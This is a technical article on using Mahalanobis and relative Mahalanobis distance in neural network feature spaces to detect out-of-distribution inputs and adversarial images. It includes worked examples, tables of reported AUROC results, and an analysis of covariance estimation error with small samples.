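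The finding may not carry over to networks trained in other ways. Prototypical Networks learn to classify by Euclidean distance to class averages. Kamoi and Kobayashi trained one on handwritten characters from many alphabets and used a different set of characters as OOD inputs. Euclidean distance detected these inputs better than Mahalanobis distance, with an AUROC of 84.71% against 80.34%. In an ordinary classifier on the same data, Euclidean distance was slightly worse than guessing, while Mahalanobis distance reached 80.65%.

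### Why a small distance is weak evidence of class membership

On the CIFAR-10 network, a large distance mostly means that an image is unusual in ways that have little to do with its category. An image that shows none of the ten categories can therefore have a small distance if it is ordinary in those ways.

A distance below the threshold is weak evidence that an image comes from CIFAR-10. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepts 45.49% of images of house numbers. If an image is equally likely to come from either set, learning that its distance is below the threshold raises the probability that it comes from CIFAR-10 from 50% to 68%.

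The evidence is even weaker when the OOD images resemble the known categories. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the same kind of threshold accepts 85.40% of near OOD images. A distance below the threshold then raises the probability that an image belongs to any of the thousand known categories, not necessarily the nearest one, from 50% to only 53%.

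### How extra directions dilute the signal

House numbers look very different from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) studied a harder case, in which the out-of-distribution (OOD) photographs are similar to the training photographs but belong to different categories. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set.

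This time, along the 120 eigen-directions with the largest variance, CIFAR-10 images were on average clearly further from the nearest class mean than CIFAR-100 test images were. Along the remaining directions, the two sets had similar distances. The full distance had an AUROC of only about 75%. When Ren and colleagues computed partial distances from the top directions, AUROC peaked at 79.72% with 76 directions. The marginal distance, which had matched the class distance on house numbers, had an AUROC of 52.88%, barely better than guessing.

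Adding directions that carry no signal can make OOD inputs harder to detect, because inputs still vary along those directions. Suppose an OOD input is shifted by 4 standard deviations in one direction and is ordinary in all the others. The shift adds 16 to its squared distance on average, however many directions there are. For a Gaussian class, the squared distance of an ordinary input has a standard deviation of √(2d) in d dimensions, so the added 16 becomes harder to distinguish from ordinary variation as d grows.

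| Directions in the sum | Average squared distance of ordinary inputs | Standard deviation | Shift of 16, in standard deviations | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 11.3 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 95% |
| 512 | 512 | 32 | 0.5 | 64% |

The input is almost impossible to miss when the distance is measured in one direction, but with 512 directions, about three in ten ordinary inputs have a distance at least as large as the one expected for this input.

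Although summing over many directions makes a larger deviation confined to a few of them harder to detect, it makes small deviations spread over all of them easier to detect. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that house numbers vary more than CIFAR-10 images even along components with very little variance. Suppose a set of OOD inputs has a standard deviation 10% larger than normal in every direction. With one direction, AUROC is 53%, barely above chance. With 503 independent directions, the squared distance rises by about 106 on average, or 3.3 standard deviations, and AUROC is about 98%.

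The simplest way to reconcile the two studies is that far and near OOD inputs differ from the training images in different ways. Far OOD inputs, such as house numbers, differ in many small respects, so the low-variance directions help to detect them. Near OOD inputs differ mainly in the few directions that distinguish one kind of object from another, so the other directions add noise.

The studies used different networks and different training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But Ren and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which they trained the network on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. The class distance scored 88.49% and the marginal distance 83.81%. So for networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the class means made no difference for house numbers but raised the score by almost five points for images that resemble the known categories.

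### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the part of the distance that has nothing to do with the classes. The relative Mahalanobis distance to class c is

R_c(x) = D²_c(x) − D²₀(x)

D²_c(x) is the squared distance to the mean of class c, computed with the shared covariance. D²₀(x) is the squared marginal distance, which ignores the class labels. The detector takes the smallest R_c(x) across classes and treats an input as more likely to be OOD when that value is larger. Apart from a constant and a factor of −½, R_c(x) is the logarithm of the ratio between the input's likelihood under a Gaussian fitted to class c and its likelihood under one fitted to all the data.

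After whitening with the shared covariance, each class has variance 1 in every direction. The whole dataset has that variance plus whatever the differences between class means add, and K class means differ along at most K − 1 directions. In every direction perpendicular to these, the class and the whole dataset have the same mean and variance, so their contributions to the relative distance cancel. The cancellation is exact if all the estimates come from the same examples, although Ren and colleagues describe it as approximate. In a ten-class network with 512 activations, the relative distance therefore depends on at most nine directions, the same ones that determine the nearest class mean.

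Ren and colleagues used simulated data in 1,024 dimensions to show how uninformative dimensions make out-of-distribution (OOD) points harder to detect. Two classes had means of −1 and 1 in the first dimension and identical distributions in the other 1,023, with a standard deviation of 0.25 throughout. The OOD points were centred on −3 and 3 in the first dimension, 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean, and matched the classes in every other dimension. A shift of 8 standard deviations adds 64 to a squared distance that has a standard deviation of about 45, so the expected AUROC is about 83%, and they measured 83.13%. With the relative distance, the contributions of the 1,023 uninformative dimensions cancelled and the AUROC was 100%.

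### Nearest and near

Subtracting D²₀(x) can't change which class is nearest, because for a given input it lowers the squared distance to every class by the same amount. If the squared distances to three classes are 500, 520 and 560 and the background distance is 490, the relative distances are 10, 30 and 70. Nearest-mean classification therefore has the same accuracy with either distance.

The comparison between inputs does change, because each input has its own background distance. We need that comparison to judge whether an input is near any class.

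The relative distance can also make this judgement worse. If the two classes in the earlier two-cluster example are equally common, the mean of all the data is (2, 1.5), and the squared background distances for the inputs (4, 0.5) and (52, −0.5) are 1.02 and 169.02.

| Input | Squared distance to A | to B | Background distance | Relative distance to A | to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.5) | 2 | 25 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 23.98 |
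| (52, −0.5) | 170 | 193 | 169.02 | 0.98 | 23.98 |

The second input has a large ordinary distance from both classes, but its relative distance is the same as the first input's. This is because it deviates only in a direction that doesn't separate A from B, and the subtraction removes that deviation. A detector that uses the relative distance could therefore, in principle, miss a very strange input.

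### How much the relative distance helps

Ren and colleagues compared the two distances on four near OOD tasks. Besides the CIFAR pairs, they used short DNA sequences from bacteria, with 10 known classes and 60 unknown ones, and CLINC, a set of requests to a digital assistant in which the OOD requests match none of the known intents. They tested networks trained from scratch, large pre-trained networks used as they were, and pre-trained networks that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on the known classes. These are most of their AUROC results:

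| Known classes and OOD set | Network | Training | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | From scratch | 74.91% | 81.01% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | From scratch | 88.49% | 89.71% |
| Bacterial DNA | Convolutional | From scratch | 53.10% | 68.98% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ViT | Pre-trained only | 67.19% | 79.91% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | CLIP | Pre-trained only | 71.40% | 81.83% |
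| CLINC | BERT | Pre-trained only | 75.48% | 91.98% |
| Bacterial DNA | BERT | Pre-trained only | 48.46% | 60.36% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ViT | Fine-tuned | 94.42% | 93.09% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ViT | Fine-tuned | 99.87% | 98.82% |
| CLINC | BERT | Fine-tuned | 97.92% | 97.62% |
| Bacterial DNA | BERT | Fine-tuned | 55.87% | 72.04% |

The table leaves out BiT, another pre-trained image network. Ren and colleagues list the same pair of figures for BiT on CIFAR-100 before and after fine-tuning, which is probably a copying error.

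The relative distance helps a great deal in networks that were only pre-trained, because it removes variation in the many properties they represent that are unrelated to the known categories. After fine-tuning, the gain disappears or becomes a small loss in every case shown except the DNA task. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning makes most of the features useful for telling known inputs from OOD ones. The small losses are consistent with this. With 100 classes, the relative distance discards at least 669 of the 768 directions in ViT's representation. If the full distance does slightly better after fine-tuning, the discarded directions must contain some useful signal.

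The DNA results also show that the ordinary distance can get worse at detection while the network gets better at classification. After 50,000 training steps, the convolutional network classified 82.20% of test sequences correctly and the ordinary distance had an AUROC of 66.19%. After 500,000 steps, accuracy had risen to 85.71% and the AUROC had fallen to 53.10%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

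Relative distance has since become a common way to detect out-of-distribution inputs. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) showed that it is formally related to Bayesian nonparametric mixture models, which allow an input to come from a previously unseen cluster.

### How well the near and far account holds up

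If low-variance directions help with far inputs, the relative distance should do worse on those inputs, because it discards many low-variance directions. Shin and Kim's results on ImageNet-1K don't show this.

| Network | Activations | Near OOD, Mahalanobis | Near OOD, relative | Far OOD, Mahalanobis | Far OOD, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 55.44% | 76.71% | 74.10% | 86.17% |
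| Swin-T | 768 | 75.20% | 78.22% | 91.51% | 92.27% |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 79.03% | 79.99% | 92.65% | 92.61% |

On ResNet-50, the relative distance greatly improves the detection of far inputs as well as near ones. This may be partly because the network has 2,048 directions, and a thousand class means can differ along at most 999 of them. The other directions, at least 1,049, cancel out of the relative distance, and in ResNet-50 they apparently add more noise than signal. In the two networks with 768 activations, no direction has to cancel completely.

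Far inputs also tend to deviate in the directions that separate the classes, so a detector can find these inputs without using the other directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi reached 88.09% using only the first 9 components. According to Shin and Kim, far inputs largely fail to activate the features typical of the class the network predicts, while near inputs activate them about as strongly as real members of the class do.

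Shin and Kim detect near inputs by measuring the Mahalanobis distance in 16 directions for each class, using that class's own covariance matrix. They find the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each representation from a few directions chosen from a large set, and keep the 16 that the class's training images activate most. Adding this score to a strong version of the ordinary distance on ResNet-50 raised the near OOD AUROC from 74.71% to 78.22%. Using 16 random directions instead gave 74.47%. This supports Ren and colleagues' view that a small number of class-related directions contain much of the signal for detecting near inputs.

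Recent work also supports Kamoi and Kobayashi's side. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) trained an autoencoder to compress and rebuild the representations of tissue images, then examined the part it failed to rebuild. This part deviated more than normal for images from an unrelated kind of breast cell sample, and the ratio to normal deviations was 1.64 times as high in low-variance directions as in high-variance ones. But weighting low-variance directions more heavily also helped with near OOD images. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 83.43% on these, compared with 77.80% for the plain length of the unrebuilt part. The near OOD images came from other cancers, species or scanners, and such differences may well appear in directions that a classifier of everyday objects would treat as irrelevant.

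*WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct evidence that both groups of directions matter. It whitened the representations of ImageNet classifiers and split them into directions that separate the classes and directions that don't. It then measured the distance to the nearest class mean in the first group and to the mean of all the data in the second. The first distance was better at detecting images from two collections of scenes and from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, while the second was better on Textures and on two sets of varied photographs, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. A weighted sum of the two distances did best on average.

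However, the near and far labels don't determine which directions work best. In Shin and Kim's benchmark, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O are all labelled far OOD, yet different directions work best for them. The directions in which an input deviates, whether a few class-related ones or many others, seem to matter more than its label. Janiak and colleagues compared many pre-trained image models and found that the best directions also depend on the network.

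### When unusual inputs are closer than ordinary ones

All these detectors assume that OOD inputs are further from the class means than ordinary inputs are. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) found a case where OOD inputs were closer. They trained two networks on EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. One learned to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones on the TUAB dataset, and the other learned to distinguish healthy people from people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia on the CAUEEG dataset. They then altered the test recordings in five ways, at three settings each, and measured how well the distance to the nearest class mean separated altered recordings from the originals.

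| Alteration | AUROC on TUAB | AUROC on CAUEEG |
|---|---|---|
| Different reference electrodes | 78.6% to 85.1% | 84.5% to 92.5% |
| Shuffled channels | 58.3% to 77.5% | 60.4% to 79.9% |
| Wrong sampling rate | 54.8% to 65.4% | 54.4% to 64.0% |
| High frequencies filtered out | 50.0% to 54.1% | 50.1% to 51.9% |
| Low frequencies filtered out | 28.5% to 34.8% | 15.3% to 26.3% |

Filtering low frequencies out of the recordings made them look more typical than the originals, and stronger filtering made this error worse. With the strongest filter on CAUEEG, a filtered recording was closer to its nearest class mean than an unfiltered one in about 85% of random pairs.

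Bomatter and Gouk don't explain this result. They discuss a similar failure in generative models, which gave the highest likelihoods to completely flat recordings, but they don't connect it to Mahalanobis distance. The filter may remove some of the variation between recordings, so that their representations bunch together near the middle of a cluster. The effect wouldn't have to be large. Each layer of their networks has 64 filters. If 64 independent activations each varied 10% less than normal around the class mean, the average squared distance would fall from 64 to 52 and AUROC would be about 20%.

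One could test this by checking whether the filtered recordings have unusually small distances, and in which directions. If they do, a detector that also flags distances well below the normal range would catch some of them. Simple inputs are also a problem in image models, where *Mahalanobis++* reports that Mahalanobis detectors do worse than other methods on some very simple sets of far OOD images.

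## Adversarial images: close to the wrong class in the representation

An adversarial image is an ordinary image that someone has changed slightly, usually by too little for a person to notice, so that a network labels it wrongly. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked a network that classified 95.01% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Changing each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range, reduced the accuracy to 0%.

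A photograph of a truck can be altered so that a network calls it a bird, though a person would still call it a truck. The distances from the photograph's representation to the class means can show whether it has moved to the birds or still lies among the trucks, in which case the mistake arises only in the output layer.

### How the wrong class draws closer

Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, followed adversarial images through the hidden layers of three small networks. Two classified MNIST digits and were right on 98.0% and 98.9% of ordinary images. The third classified CIFAR-10 images and was right on 87.2% of ordinary images.

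The study used four types of attack, each keeping a different measure of change to the image small. One changes as few pixels as possible, about 10 of the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image. Another, called PGD (projected gradient descent), changes almost every pixel but limits the largest change to any one pixel. The other two keep the total change small, measured as the sum of either the absolute changes or their squares. The one that uses squares is called CW, after its inventors, Carlini and Wagner.

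For each original image, Pócoš and colleagues made an adversarial version and a version with the same amount of random noise. At each layer, they measured the average distance from each version to the training images of the true class, the wrongly predicted class and the other classes. These are distances to the members of a class instead of to its mean. They don't say which distance they used, but it was probably Euclidean, as in their later measurements.

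In the later layers, adversarial images moved closer to the wrong class that the network predicted, while their distance from the true class slowly rose. They were also closer on average to the predicted class than to the other wrong classes, and this was already true before the attack. These attacks succeed if the network predicts any wrong class, and the closest one is usually the easiest to reach. If an attack makes the network classify a handwritten 4 as a 9, the network probably already represented that 4 as somewhat like a 9.

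Average distances aren't comparable between layers with different numbers of activations, so Pócoš and colleagues also counted neighbours. They took images that an attack had moved from one particular class to another and calculated what share of the nearest training images from those two classes belonged to the true class. With PGD, almost all the neighbours came from the wrong class after several layers in two of the networks, but only at the end in the third. With the two attacks that keep the total change small, most of the neighbours often still came from the true class near the last hidden layer.

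The network still mislabelled those images. This can happen because such attacks search for the smallest change that works, which leaves the representation only just past the output layer's boundary. That boundary may not exactly match the one implied by counting Euclidean neighbours.

In a third measurement, each representation was expressed as a weighted mix of nearby training images' representations, and the images themselves were then blended with the same weights. The blended images moved closer to the wrong class in almost all cases. The change was gradual in the network with fully connected layers and happened mostly in the last few hidden layers of the two convolutional networks.

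### What the earlier layers retain

Studies of larger networks have found a similar progression. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, classified adversarial CIFAR-10 images by the nearest class mean at each layer, using Euclidean distance. In early layers, this method classified about 40% of the images correctly, although the attack could reduce the network's own accuracy to 0%. This advantage disappeared in later layers.

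Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, compared representations with class means using cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them, instead of distance. In each of three middle layers of a 20-layer ResNet, the most similar class mean was that of the true class for more than 35% of adversarial images. Sun and colleagues then used a vote among these layers to classify every image that a detector had flagged as adversarial. This raised accuracy on adversarial images from 4.91% to 44.17%, but lowered it on ordinary images from 92.03% to 82.77%. The attack targeted only the network's final output, so an attack on the middle layers might lower accuracy more.

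Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, show the same pattern. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, altered 500 images so that the final representation of each would match that of a randomly chosen target image. In the first three of the network's 12 layers, the altered image's representation stayed very similar to the original's. The two diverged gradually over the next six layers. In the last three, the altered image's representation became sharply less similar to the original's and more similar to the target's. The attack is designed to produce a match at the end, so the small change in the early layers is more informative.

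### Where the image ends up

Mao and colleagues plotted the last-hidden-layer representations of ordinary bird images, ordinary truck images and adversarial truck images that the network labelled as birds. In a network not trained to resist attacks, the adversarial trucks were in the centre of the bird cluster.

The plot uses t-SNE, which is designed to reduce many dimensions to two while keeping neighbours together. It doesn't preserve distances, so a point in the middle of a plotted cluster could be unusually far from the class mean in the full space. Mao and colleagues give numerical distances only for networks trained to resist attacks. In one trained on adversarial CIFAR-10 images, the average distance from an adversarial image to ordinary images of the wrong class was 1.05 times the average distance between two ordinary images of that class. This distance also depends only on angles.

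Su and colleagues measured both angle and length in undefended networks. They altered CIFAR-10 training images to make the network assign each one to a chosen wrong class, and the attack always succeeded. The average representation of the images moved to a class lay in almost the same direction from the centre of the data as the real class mean. This was a large move, since the means of different classes were about 96 degrees apart. Random noise of the same size hardly disturbed the clusters.

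The match was worse in other respects. Some of these averages were much further from the centre than others, whereas the real class means were all about equally far from it. The individual adversarial images were also more scattered than ordinary members of the class. An adversarial image can therefore lie in the direction of the wrong class without being typical of it.

### Nearest to the wrong class and still far from it

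The two-cluster example shows how this can happen. Let class A be trucks and class B be birds, and suppose an attacker moves the truck at (4, 0.5) towards and then past the bird mean at (4, 3). The softmax probabilities below use the weights derived from the two Gaussian clusters.

| Position | Squared distance to A | to B | Softmax probability of B | Share of B at least this far from its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
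| (4, 0.5), before the attack | 2 | 25 | 0.001% | 0.0004% |
| (4, 1.5), just past the boundary | 10 | 9 | 62% | 1.1% |
| (4, 3), at B's mean | 37 | 0 | over 99.999% | 100% |
| (4, 5), beyond B's mean | 101 | 16 | over 99.999% | 0.03% |

B is the nearest class in the last three rows, but only the image at B's mean looks like an ordinary bird. An image just past the boundary lies in the gap between the clusters, where few images of either class fall. An image that overshoots B's mean is also unusual, but its softmax probability doesn't show this.

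An attack can also change the representation along directions that have little to do with the classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that adversarial images vary more than ordinary ones even in low-variance directions. In a layer with 512 activations, an adversarial image of a truck might have a squared distance of 640 to the bird mean and 700 to the truck mean. It would be nearer to the bird mean, but 640 is four standard deviations above 512, the average squared distance for members of a Gaussian cluster.

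### How well the distance detects adversarial images

Lee and colleagues tested their detector on four attacks, using the version that combines several layers and adjusts the input. FGSM changes every pixel in a single step, BIM repeats this in smaller steps, and DeepFool and CW look for the smallest change that works. The comparison method, LID (local intrinsic dimensionality), uses the pattern of distances from an image to its nearest neighbours. These are the AUROC figures for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10:

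| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | LID, trained only on FGSM | Mahalanobis, trained only on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.69% | 99.94% | 99.69% | 99.94% |
| BIM | 96.28% | 99.57% | 95.38% | 98.91% |
| DeepFool | 88.51% | 91.57% | 71.86% | 78.06% |
| CW | 82.23% | 95.84% | 77.53% | 93.90% |

In Lee and colleagues' results table, AUROC on the CW attack improves from 82.9% to 95.8%. The paper's introduction wrongly describes these figures as the share of adversarial images caught when the detector accepts 95% of normal ones. Across two networks and three datasets, the Mahalanobis detector did worse than LID in only one of 24 comparisons when both had trained on the attack being tested.

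These results are only indirect evidence that adversarial images lie far from the nearest class mean. The detector learns each layer's weight from examples of attacks, so it could in principle learn to treat an unusually small distance at some layer as a sign of an attack. Lee and colleagues also found that earlier layers often detected DeepFool images better than the final layer.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) gives more direct evidence from the distance itself. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a distance threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images flagged 98% of PGD images. It flagged only 70% of SVHN house numbers, so the adversarial images were easier to detect than pictures from outside the ten categories. A threshold on the highest softmax probability flagged none of the PGD images. This is what one would expect if many of them overshoot the wrong class,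 as in the last row of the two-cluster table.

The distance can also fail to detect adversarial images. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a test on networks that classify faces as real or fake, in which the adversarial images were 1,002 generated faces altered to evade such networks. In one network, the distance to the nearer class mean separated them from all the other images with an AUROC of only 51.5%, where chance is 50%. Real photographs that had only been JPEG-compressed were almost always further away than the adversarial images. A large distance shows that an image is unusual for the network, which can happen without any tampering.

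Borji found that attacks designed against Mahalanobis detectors can defeat them. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes the same weakness in its work on medical images.

### What the representation resembles and what the image shows

If the representation of an adversarial truck image is nearest to the bird mean, it resembles the representations of birds, which helps explain why the network classifies the image as a bird. But the image still shows a truck, and the distance provides no separate information about what it shows.

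A large distance is sometimes a sign that a picture shows nothing recognisable. Pócoš and colleagues made noise patterns that their networks assigned to a class with at least 95% confidence. Towards the last layers, these patterns split into ten clusters, one per class, but remained well separated from real test images. Most adversarial images, however, were mixed in with the test images.

Borji studied pictures with large, visible changes that leave the network's label correct. In a pilot, five people recognised only 8% of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 images, while the network still classified all of them correctly. The Mahalanobis detector flagged every such image when applied to the ResNet, but only 43% to 50% when applied to a small vision transformer.

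Islam and colleagues show why no choice of distance can remove this limit. In the vision transformer they studied, two pictures that look identical to a person can have very different representations, and two unrelated pictures can have nearly the same one. If two pictures have exactly the same representation at some layer, every distance computed from that layer is the same for both, so telling them apart requires an earlier layer or the pictures themselves.

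## Simulated clusters with too few samples

All the distances above depend on class means and covariance matrices that researchers estimated from examples. When there are few examples compared with the number of activations, new members of a class appear much further from its mean than they really are. Simulations show this most clearly because the true mean and covariance matrix are known.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, generated two sets of points from the same Gaussian cluster, with variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. They estimated the mean and covariance matrix from the first set, the training points, and measured each point's Mahalanobis distance from the estimated mean in both sets. Any difference between the two sets' distances must come from the estimation.

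In one simulation, each set had 5,000 points in 2,000 dimensions. These figures are close to those for a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, which has 2,048 activations in its last hidden layer and 5,000 training images per class. The test points lay much further from the estimated mean than the training points did. Maciejewski and colleagues concluded that a detector could recognise OOD inputs only beyond a distance of about 62. With 20,000 points, this minimum distance fell to about 50.

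### Why new members lie too far out

Suppose we estimate the mean x̄ and covariance matrix S from n samples in d dimensions. We can derive the expected squared distance of a new member x in three steps.

1. The new member varies around the true mean with covariance Σ, and the estimated mean varies around it with covariance Σ/n. The two are independent, so x − x̄ has covariance (1 + 1/n)Σ. With the true Σ in the formula, the squared distance would average d(1 + 1/n).
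2. S is correct on average, but its inverse is too large. For Gaussian data, S⁻¹ averages (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) times Σ⁻¹.
3. For Gaussian data, S is also independent of x̄, so the two factors multiply:

E[D²] = d (1 + 1/n)(n − 1)/(n − d − 2)

The second step causes most of the error. If we estimate two variances of 1 as 0.5 and 1.5, the estimates have the right average, but their reciprocals, 2 and 0.67, average 1.33 instead of 1. The errors are larger when there are many dimensions. With 5,000 samples in 2,000 dimensions, the variances along the eigen-directions of S range from about 0.14 to 2.7, although every true variance is 1. The distance formula divides by these variances, so a new member gets a large distance along directions in which the training points happened to vary little.

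For 5,000 samples in 2,000 dimensions, the expected squared distance is about 3,336, which corresponds to a distance of about 58. *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, gives the distribution of a new member's squared distance. It is an F distribution multiplied by a constant, and the formula above gives its mean.

Training points behave differently because S was fitted to them. Their squared distances always add up to (n − 1)d, so the average is d(n − 1)/n. Here that is just under 2,000, which corresponds to a distance of about 45. This holds for a cluster of any shape and however inaccurate S is, so we can't use the average training distance to detect a bad estimate.

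The formula for new members holds only when n > d + 2. With d + 1 or d + 2 samples, the covariance matrix has an inverse, but the expected squared distance is infinite. With d samples or fewer, the matrix has no inverse. The pseudo-inverse still gives a distance, but every training point is then normally the same distance from the mean.

The effect also makes the chi-squared ranges given earlier too low for new examples. In a layer with 768 activations, most members of a Gaussian class should have squared distances between 690 and 846. But if the estimates of the mean and covariance come from 2,000 examples, new members have an average squared distance of 1,249, so nearly all of them would look like outliers.

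### What a small sample costs a detector

The limits of 62 and 50 are each about 3.6 standard deviations above the average distance of a new member, which is 58 with 5,000 samples and 47 with 20,000, so almost no new members lie beyond them. But the same estimation error inflates the distances of OOD inputs, so the fall from 62 to 50 exaggerates how much the extra samples help. A point needs a true shift of about 17.5 standard deviations from the class mean to reach an expected squared distance of 62² with 5,000 samples, and 15.8 to reach 50² with 20,000. Even with the true covariance matrix, an equally strict threshold would require a shift of about 15.3.

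Most of the difficulty in this simulation comes from the number of dimensions, which makes the shift small relative to the spread of new members' squared distances. Too few samples make it worse by multiplying the gap between OOD inputs and new members, measured in units of that spread, by about √(1 − d/n). The table gives the expected figures for 2,000 dimensions and OOD inputs shifted by 8 standard deviations.

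| Samples | Distance of training points | Distance of new members | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 45 | 207 | 56% |
| 2,500 | 45 | 100 | 62% |
| 5,000 | 45 | 58 | 71% |
| 20,000 | 45 | 47 | 75% |
| Unlimited | 45 | 45 | 76% |

Maciejewski and colleagues tested the same shift and reported a much larger benefit from more data. Their measure of separation between OOD and test points rose from 39 with 5,000 samples to 154 with 50,000. However, this measure was a t-statistic, which grows with the number of points compared, and they increased the test set along with the training set. Correcting for the number of points gives a rise from about 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations, in line with the table.

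A "robust" estimator of the covariance matrix widened the gap between training and test distances. This estimator protects against outliers by relying on the most tightly packed subset of the training points.

Another of their simulations supports the earlier finding that many small deviations are easier to detect than one moderate shift. They gave 1,000 of the cluster's 2,000 features a correlation of 0.5 with one another and left the OOD points uncorrelated. With 20,000 samples, the t-statistic for a shift of 8 rose from 95 to 1,278. The correlation halves the cluster's variance in 999 directions, so the OOD points have twice the cluster's variance in each of them. With the true covariance matrix, this extra variance alone would raise the OOD points' average squared distance from 2,000 to about 3,000, while the shift adds at most 128.

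Finally, they compared Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor (LOF), which needs no covariance matrix and instead tests whether the training points around an input are less densely packed than those around its neighbours. They used two clusters in up to 2,000 dimensions and a shared covariance. With 1,000 training points per cluster in 2,000 dimensions, the AUROC was about 50% for Mahalanobis distance and over 80% for LOF. With 10,000 per cluster, the two AUROCs were much closer.

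The 50% result is unsurprising. After we subtract the two class means, 2,000 points vary in at most 1,998 directions, so their covariance matrix has no inverse in 2,000 dimensions. Methods based on Euclidean distance also have an advantage in this simulation because the clusters are perfectly round. Estimating the covariance of such clusters can only add error, whereas in a real network it may correct for differences in spread.

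### When one class has more samples than another

So far the error has affected only whether an input looks near a class. If each class has its own covariance matrix and the classes have different numbers of samples, the error can also change which class is nearest.

Suppose classes A and B have the same true covariance matrix in 2,000 dimensions, but we have 5,000 samples of A and 2,500 of B. Let δ be the true distance between the class means. A new member of B has an expected squared distance of 10,040 from B's estimated mean and 3,336 + 1.667δ² from A's. The δ² term is multiplied by 1.667 because the error in A's estimated covariance matrix inflates the separation between the classes too. The two expected squared distances are equal when δ² is about 4,021, or δ is about 63.

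New members of B are therefore nearer to A's mean, on average, unless the class means are more than about 63 standard deviations apart. With the true means and covariance matrix, a separation of 4 standard deviations would be enough to classify 97.7% of inputs correctly. The distances also vary little compared with the bias, so when the means are 10 standard deviations apart, virtually every new member of B is nearer to A's mean.

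A shared covariance removes most of this problem because both distances then use the same inverse matrix, whose errors inflate them by the same factor on average. The remaining noise in the class means adds about d/n to the squared distance from each class, before that common factor. In this example it adds 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, so a separation of 0.63 is enough for B's members to be nearer to B on average.

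Very small classes can still be at a disadvantage. If B has 20 samples, the noise in its mean adds 2,000/20 = 100 to the squared distance, and the means must be about 10 standard deviations apart to offset this. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (Hjort, 1986), a monograph on reading symbols from scanned maps, includes an outlier test that corrects for this noise by multiplying the squared distance to each class by n/(n + 1), where n is that class's number of samples. For B, this cancels the 5% that the noise adds. The same correction can be used when comparing classes.

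These errors arise even though the two classes have exactly the same spread. Classes that truly differ in spread raise a separate problem.

### Results in trained networks

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) give the clearest evidence from a real network in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*. They trained RoBERTa, a language model with 768 activations per layer, to classify requests to a digital assistant by what the user wanted, using only five examples of each type. They used the distance to detect requests of unknown types. With a covariance matrix estimated from the 60 training requests, AUROC was 85.0% and FPR@95 was 75.4%. Estimating the matrix from about 30,000 requests, with the same network, raised AUROC to 98.9% and lowered FPR@95 to 4.9%.

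The network had therefore already separated known requests from unknown ones, and the poor covariance estimate had hidden this. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 requests, even though 400 samples are too few for an invertible matrix in 768 dimensions. The representations probably vary mainly in far fewer directions. Shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one, recovered much of the loss without extra data.

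In image networks, the evidence is less clear. Maciejewski and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169, with 1,664 activations, on CIFAR-100. They compared Mahalanobis distance with Euclidean distance and with standardised Euclidean distance, which uses a diagonal covariance for each class. "Noise" means randomly generated images. These are the AUROC figures:

| Training data | OOD set | Euclidean | Standardised Euclidean | Shared covariance | Per-class covariance | LOF |
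|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 98.81% | 94.57% | 100% | 100% | 99.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.00% | 86.59% | 91.13% | 89.33% | 93.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.38% | 86.30% | 78.18% | 85.91% | 87.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 98.99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.21% | 85.85% | 81.82% | 81.31% | 83.46% |
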